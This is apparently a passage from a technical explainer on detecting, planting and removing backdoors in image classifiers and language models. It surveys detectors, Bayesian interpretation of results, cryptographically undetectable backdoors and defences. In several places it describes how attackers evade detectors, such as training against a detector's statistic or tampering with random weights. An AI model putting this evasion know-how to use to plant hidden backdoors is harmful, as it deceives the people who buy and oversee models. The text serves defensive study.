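Here x is the original picture, p is the pattern, and the mask m is 1 at the pixels that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. During the search, m can take values in between, so that the optimiser can adjust it gradually. For a chosen output label t, the search looks for the m and p that minimise

average over the pictures of loss(model(x′), t) + λ × size of m

The loss is small when the model gives the altered picture the label t. The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets how heavily. Without the second term, the search could cover every stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign.

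Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) used this objective in *Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential detector. It proceeds as follows:

1. The tester takes some clean pictures and chooses a label t.
2. The optimiser starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and repeatedly adjusts both in the direction that lowers the objective.
3. It changes λ along the way, to find the smallest patch that still gives almost every picture the label t.
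4. The tester repeats this for every label and compares the sizes of the patches.

A label with an unusually small patch is suspicious. If the patches for most labels cover about 100 pixels and the one for "speed limit 80" covers 12, a backdoor may be providing a shortcut to that label. Neural Cleanse measures how far each patch size lies from the median, in units of about 1.5 times the median absolute deviation, and flags a label whose patch is more than two units below the median. If the median absolute deviation is 10 pixels, one unit is about 15 pixels, and the 12-pixel patch is almost six units below the median.

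The tester can then easily check a positive result from trigger inversion by printing the recovered patch, sticking it on a sign and seeing what the classifier does. A working patch does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor, though, because clean models can have natural shortcuts too.

The search takes a lot of computation. According to Yu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days to inspect a model with 250 classes. The blue-square backdoor turns only stop signs into speed limits, so a search that averages over all kinds of sign might miss it. Searching every ordered pair of labels separately takes 1,806 searches for a classifier with 43 labels. Reese and colleagues describe a method called K-Arm that avoids running the search to the end for every label. It repeatedly picks a label to work on, favouring those whose patches are small or shrinking fast, and cuts scanning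 time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods.

Every such search also needs an assumption about what a trigger looks like. TopoTrigger, another method from the TrojAI programme, favours patches that form a single connected shape and generates several different candidates in case the first is wrong. This helps to find a sticker, but not a change to the tint of the whole picture. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier methods for assuming small, fixed triggers. Its method starts from an ordinary picture or random noise, strengthens the neurons that most affect the output, and flags the model if more than half the resulting pictures get the same label. The paper reports about twice the detection performance of earlier methods on stealthy attacks, but considers only models with one trigger and one target label.

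An attacker can also interfere with the gradient. Reese and colleagues report that backdoored models often respond smoothly around inputs that contain the trigger, which helps the optimiser find it. One of the TrojAI teams designed an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model responds around those inputs. Gradient-based searches failed to detect the backdoor, which still worked.

### Weight analysis and the TrojAI results

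In *weight analysis*, testers look for a backdoor in the model's parameters without running the model on any inputs. They usually collect many clean and backdoored models of the same type, compute statistics of their parameters, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is much faster than trigger inversion and requires no guess about the shape of the trigger, but testers need a collection of reference models that resemble the model under test.

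Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available. It performed much worse on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant among so many parameters. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an example of the decline from research on language models. One detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, and thresholds chosen for one size did not work for another. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

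The TrojAI teams reported these results for different types of model:

| Type of model | What the method looks for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | a trigger, sought in the pixels and in the model's internal features | 93% detection accuracy |
| Models that answer questions about pictures | a trigger with one part in the picture and another in the question | AUC of 0.92, up from 0.60 |
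| Agents that steer through a simulated world with lava | unusual sensitivity of the agent's choices to what it observes | AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a new environment without retuning |
| Language models in the contest round of April 2024 | text that the model has memorised unusually strongly | AUC of 1.00 |

The rows come from different experiments, so they do not show which type of model is easiest to inspect. The image classifier result, for instance, comes from public image datasets and published attacks such as BadNets.

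The AUC of 1.00 for language models means that every backdoored model in the round ranked above every clean one, but the tester still has to choose the score above which a model counts as backdoored. The same method had a cross-entropy loss of 0.28, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 76 per cent each time. The method also assumes that the model has memorised the trigger and its response as a rare sequence.

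Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis, and consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for them. They do not claim to have solved the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take around 10 billion years. A trigger may also be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, which no list of phrases would cover.

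The teams also acknowledge that methods that work on images often fail on text, and that adapting a method from one to the other took significant work. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody can yet be certain of removing it completely without damaging the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that most existing detectors require the form of the trigger, the poisoned data or examples of the bad behaviour, none of which a buyer normally has.

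### Making a language model reveal its trigger

Searching through all phrases for a trigger is impossible, so several groups have tried to get the model itself to produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts fragments that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger.

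A good candidate has three effects on the model. The attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the candidate are low, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs strongly from what the model would have produced without the candidate. The scanner combines these three signals into one score, so it requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88 per cent, with no false alarms. According to AI News, the comparison group contained 13 clean models. The calculation used for failure-free tests puts the false-alarm rate below 21 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so 13 clean results are encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. AI News adds that the method focuses on fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers may be harder to reconstruct.

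The method's extraction step yields less useful text when a model has not memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this step on a backdoor they had built, which was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

Their alternative is to train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts rarely include the trigger, so the second model learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, and the two models disagree most on prompts near the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the disagreement on triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with less than 4 for prompts that almost matched the trigger. For a backdoor that required both a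 claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, the figures were only 7 and 3.7.

An auditor would read the prompts with the largest disagreement and look for what they have in common. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on every model with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They deliberately placed a few of the groups near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That assumption is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for a random string or an obscure combination of topics.

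Hasan and Hossain's 20 everyday prompts had exposed only one backdoor in 120 combinations of prompt and model. They also used a simpler search method that needs no access to the model's parameters. They fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. A model trained on poisoned examples may drift towards those examples. One chain began with "Can you help me?", moved on to questions about data and reached a backdoor at the sixth step.

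This exposed backdoors in 23 of the 120 combinations and in five of the six models, all but a version of Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters. Hasan and Hossain also ran the chains on the six original models, which had no backdoor, and got two false alarms, both from Llama-3.2. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras while describing uses of AI, and in the other it had invented a science-fiction story about surveillance. The backdoored Llama-3.2 produced only one alarm, also for surveillance, so a tester comparing alarms would have suspected the clean model more.

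Five detections out of six is also a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent. Stopping every chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain found this limit from the same results. Their heavily poisoned models were unusually easy to expose, and the output named the type of attack in plain words. An attacker who used a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of ordinary ones would probably produce much less drift.

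Knowing what the backdoor does should make the search easier. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that a tester knows the harmful action and wants to find what leads to it, such as the belief that the year is 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal activations that produced the action, then interpreted those changes. They recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

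### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

Khilar tried to read a trigger from the parameters without running the suspect model. The tester needs the suspect's base model and at least five clean models fine-tuned from it, plus one more as a reference. The experiments used small models that answered questions about capital cities. A phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

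Fine-tuning changes the matrices through which a model processes each token. If it has taught the model to watch for "ledger", it should have changed the early matrices in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Khilar measures the size of this effect, σ, for every token in the vocabulary. The raw measurement is almost useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change its response to the same tokens. In two unrelated clean versions, the measurements had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

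z = (σ in the suspect − average σ among clean models) / standard deviation among clean models

It then reports the token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. Khilar fixed the procedure before the test triggers were created. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models that counted towards the main result, the top candidate out of about 50,000 tokens was a piece of the real trigger. Someone who gets "ledger" still has to guess the rest of the phrase, but that is a far smaller search.

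The same statistic can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. The tester flags any model that scores higher than every clean model in a held-out group. This test caught all the backdoored models, but when Khilar tried six clean models trained in a different way, the difference in training caused two of them to be wrongly flagged. Both had used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and they exceeded the threshold by about 5 per cent.

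Khilar then rescaled every model's changes to a standard size before comparing them. None of the six clean models now triggered the alarm, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may also not know which learning rate, data or software its supplier used, and each could shift the statistic differently.

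An attacker who knew the method defeated it easily. Khilar added the detector's own statistic to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The method, which had previously found the trigger in both test designs, no longer found it in either. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. In each of these models the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but combining the places into a single answer hid it. Reporting one candidate per place might restore detection, but it is unknown how many false alarms this would cause.

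The largest model in the main experiments had half a billion parameters. All the models learned one artificial task, and the trigger appeared in one in eight training examples. It is an open question whether the method would work on a model a hundred times larger with a much smaller share of poisoned data.

### What a search that finds nothing supports

A tester who has searched a model and found no trigger can use two measured rates to interpret the result. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Suppose these are 90 and 5 per cent, and the tester initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor. By Bayes' rule,

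probability of a backdoor after a negative result = (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0011

The search has lowered the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. In a batch of 10,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor and the detector would miss 10 of them. It would also pass 9,405 of the 9,900 clean models, so about 1 in 940 of the models that passed would have a backdoor. The detector would flag the other 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so a flagged model has only a 15 per cent chance of having a backdoor until someone confirms the trigger.

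When a trigger is rare, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor far more than random testing can. For a trigger that appears once in a trillion inputs, ten million clean tests lowered that probability only from 1 per cent to 0.99999 per cent. The search is stronger evidence because the testers have seen the detector succeed on other models with rare triggers.

This is also its weakness, because the 90 per cent describes the backdoors on which someone measured it. If the supplier used a kind that the detector cannot recognise, the detector will flag the model no more often than a clean one, and may not flag it at all. The same negative result then has a very different meaning:

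| Detection rate for the kind of backdoor in question | Probability of a backdoor after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.53% |
| 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate | 1.00% |
| 0% | 1.05% |

A tester usually does not know which row applies and has to average over them. If nine in ten backdoors that a supplier might plant are familiar and the rest are detected no better than by chance, the probability of a backdoor after a negative result is 0.2 per cent, nearly twice the original answer. If half are unfamiliar, it is 0.56 per cent, and even a detector that never missed a familiar backdoor could not lower it below about 0.5 per cent.

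A large validation set does not remove this uncertainty. Yu and colleagues tested a backdoor detector for image classifiers on more than 6,000 backdoored models and over 700 clean ones. The detector feeds random numbers into the last part of the model, which turns internal features into labels, and checks whether the predictions concentrate on one label. This takes about 13 milliseconds per model. It correctly flagged 99.03 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of the clean ones. At these rates, a negative result would lower a 1 per cent estimated probability of a backdoor to about 1 in 10,000.

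But the 6,000 models contained only 21 types of attack, so the relevant sample size for predicting how well the detector will work on a new type is closer to 21 than to 6,000. Even if it had worked on all 21, and these were a random sample of the types attackers will use, it could still miss up to 13 per cent of types at the 95 per cent confidence level. They were not a random sample, because researchers can include only attacks they know about.

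Attackers can also choose a backdoor because detectors miss it. If a detector is public, a dishonest supplier can run it on ten versions of a model and deliver one that passes, or train a model to evade it, as Khilar did. The detection rate for that supplier's models is then close to zero, even if the published rate is high. The carmaker can make this harder by keeping some of its detection methods secret or by using several that work in different ways.

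A second search is more useful if it can find backdoors that the first one missed. If two detectors each have a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, two negative results lower the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. If both look for memorised training text, they will probably miss the same models, and the second negative result may leave the probability almost unchanged. Testers can check this by running both detectors on the same collection of backdoored models and counting the models that both miss, though the result applies only to the kinds of backdoor in the collection.

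## Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some kinds of backdoor will escape detection however much detectors improve, if certain standard assumptions of cryptography are true.

In their example, a bank pays a service provider to train a model to decide on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest provider could still build in a backdoor. The provider could then sell its use to applicants, telling each one which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to get the loan approved.

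### Advantage and computational assumptions

A detector is any procedure that examines a model and either flags it as backdoored or passes it. Its *advantage* measures how much better it does than guessing:

advantage = | P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model) |

A detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has an advantage of 0.85. If the advantage is zero, the tester learns nothing from the result.

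Goldwasser and colleagues compare the attacker's models with models produced by running a specified training algorithm honestly on the same kind of data. A backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage in telling the two apart. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, roughly the length of the secret key. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is *negligible* if, for every fixed k, it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ as n grows. For example, 2^−n is negligible, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10^−39. Repeating the test any feasible number of times cannot make such an advantage useful.

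In *black-box undetectability*, the detector can submit any inputs, choosing each one based on earlier outputs, but cannot look inside the model. In *white-box undetectability*, it also receives the complete model, including every parameter.

The definition has to limit the tester's computing time, because a tester who could try every possible input would find the trigger. The proofs therefore rely on a *computational assumption*, a belief that no efficient method exists for some problem. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography would fail without them.

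### Triggers that only the key holder can make

The black-box theorem applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can use such a key to plant a backdoor in a model. The supplier can then slightly alter any input so that the model gives a chosen output, but nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

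The high-entropy image trigger in ImpNet is also practically impossible to guess, but anyone who learns the pattern can reuse it. The signature-based backdoor is *non-replicable*, so even a large collection of triggered inputs does not help an outsider make a new one. For example, a bank that catches one doctored application can block it but cannot use it to predict others.

This theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the model. An engineer might recognise the added components and reject the model, but reading it would not reveal a working trigger.

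The white-box theorems show that a backdoor can be hidden even from that engineer, but they cover far fewer models. The main one concerns *random Fourier features*, a training method in which the network's first layer is set to random numbers and never trained. A supplier can choose numbers that look random to anyone without the key but contain a pattern that the key holder can exploit. The proof also assumes that the trained model's output is never too close to the decision threshold, which ensures that the trigger works.

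| Models covered | What the tester can examine | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Models from any training procedure | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | The complete model and its training data | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | The complete model and its training data | It is hard to detect a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables |

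With random Fourier features, the key holder makes the same small change to every input, so anyone who obtains an original input and its triggered copy can work out the key. Even proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not protect the client, because the supplier has tampered only with the random numbers. The client would have to supply those numbers or verify how the supplier drew them.

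### What undetectability means for measured failure rates

Suppose testers run N inputs through a model and count K failures. They could use the count as a detector by flagging any model with more than k failures. If the backdoor is undetectable, this detector has at most a negligible advantage, δ, whatever value of k they choose. The average count is

average K = P(K > 0) + P(K > 1) + … + P(K > N − 1)

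Each of these N probabilities differs by at most δ between backdoored and clean models, so the average failure counts differ by at most N × δ and the average measured failure rates by at most δ. If δ is 10^−30 and the average measured rate for clean models is 1 in a million, the average for backdoored models is the same to at least 29 decimal places.

This holds for any feasible campaign, whether testers draw inputs from the operational profile P or search for a trigger, adjusting the search after each output. The earlier comparison of two models with the same test record covered only inputs drawn from P. If the backdoor is black-box undetectable, a search that uses only inputs and outputs also fails to tell the models apart. If it is white-box undetectable, trigger inversion and weight analysis fail too.

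Once the key holder supplies inputs, the backdoored model's failure rate rises with the attack share q, as it did for the stickered stop signs. The clean model's failure rate stays about the same, unless the attacker's small changes make that model fail for some other reason.

Tests of robustness have the same problem. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a supplier could imitate a training method that produces models with no adversarial examples. Every input to the supplier's model would have a slightly altered copy that changes the output, but no efficient test could distinguish this model from a robust one.

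### The 2026 implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether building the backdoor required specialist cryptographic tools and found that they could build it with ordinary scientific software.

In the main experiment, each input consisted of 64 numbers. The backdoored model classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean model. The secret key changed the backdoored model's output on 86.9 per cent of inputs, and on at least 99.8 per cent with a stricter setting. Six statistical tests, three on the parameters and three on the outputs, showed no significant difference between the two models. Repeating some of the tests at ten settings, with up to 128 numbers per input, gave the same result.

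The experiment shows that the mechanism works and that some standard tests miss it, but it is weak evidence that no test could find it. Collins and colleagues also compared clean models with each other to rule out that the tests were too insensitive, and again found no difference. This shows that the tests did not raise false alarms, but not that they could detect a backdoor. Trying them on a badly hidden backdoor would have been more informative. Collins and colleagues did not try a detector that adapts its queries, and they do not claim that the underlying mathematical problem is hard at such small sizes.

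The model was also easy to fool without the real key, since a random fake key changed its output on 49 per cent of inputs. Collins and colleagues treat this as chance level, which is reasonable for showing that the real key matters. But if fake keys succeed independently, an outsider who tried three would change the output on 87 per cent of inputs.

They also suggest that the theorem leaves open a way to catch an attacker. Because the key holder makes the same change to every input, repeated attacks could leave a recognisable pattern in stored inputs, even though the model looks clean.

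### Which models and attackers the theorems cover

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that existing attacks are undetectable. Detectors have found many planted triggers, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning the training data would probably leave traces that a white-box detector could find.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) attempts to extend the white-box result beyond the networks covered in 2022. It relies on a cryptographic method that scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this method as still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for modern networks. Defences that inspect parameters failed to stop it in experiments, but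 the paper does not prove full white-box undetectability. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger, statistical form of white-box undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the tester's computing power. The white-box result may therefore not stay restricted to networks with one hidden layer, but for the models that companies use, white-box undetectability is still mostly a conjecture or depends on impractical tools.

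*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such attackers cannot plant a trigger condition that is infeasible to learn. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger by running the same training.

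Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Planting and reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but stayed at chance level when the secret was cryptographically hard.

This result is most useful after an attack, when the defender may have collected triggered inputs, but the carmaker has none before release. A trigger such as a long random password is easy to learn from examples but infeasible to guess without them, so a poisoned model could still pass every feasible black-box test.

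### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano and colleagues gave the defender the easier task of judging whether a given input is the trigger. In their game, the trigger is random, and ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor may change the model's output.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender can proceed as follows:

1. Draw some ordinary inputs and record the suspect model's outputs.
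2. Use these to predict the output for the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and suspect a trigger if most predictions disagree with the model's actual output.

This works because a rare backdoor hardly ever affects the samples, so the predictions follow the original model. The best possible defence has an error rate proportional to d × ε, up to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10 million, d × ε is 1 in 10,000. A rarer trigger makes this defence more reliable, although it makes random testing less likely to find the backdoor.

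The defence may take too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions, a defence can check an input in no more time than it takes to run the tree once, if all inputs are equally likely.

Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size. Neural networks can represent all such programs, so the same limit applies to neural networks in general. Networks from ordinary training may be easier to defend, but nobody has proved this. The positive results also require a random trigger, which a real attacker does not have to use.

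### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, but further training on trustworthy data can fail to do so. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can convert any neural network into one that produces the same outputs but does not change under standard further training.

They also analysed *smoothing*, in which the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. For outputs between −1 and 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r changes the average by at most

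e × √2 × r / σ ≈ 3.84 × r / σ

A trigger that moves the input by a tenth of σ can therefore change the average output by no more than 0.38, whatever the supplier did to the model. A larger σ blocks larger triggers but makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows σ can also use a trigger too large for that σ to block.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add that smoothing fails if the supplier has corrupted the model's outputs on every input around a chosen target. They propose methods that avoid those inputs and remove backdoors without detecting them.

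The simplest case is a model that estimates a quantity that is almost a linear function of the inputs. To check a suspicious input without running the model on it, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with it, chosen so that each on its own follows the ordinary distribution. The defender runs the model on those two, extends the line through its outputs to estimate the value at the suspicious input, and repeats this many times. The median of these estimates is safe to use, because a model that is accurate on almost all ordinary inputs will usually be right on both random ones.

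Extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the estimate for a model with 100 input values is guaranteed to be within 10,000 euros only if the model is accurate to within 5 euros on almost all ordinary inputs. The paper improves on this when the noise in the true values is harmless. It also gives methods for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

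All these methods require the correct answers to follow a known mathematical pattern. The attacker can't change that pattern, so the defender doesn't need to assume anything about how the supplier built the model. The model only has to be accurate, which a small random test can check. However, nobody knows a comparably simple formula that links the pixels of a traffic sign image to the correct label. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.
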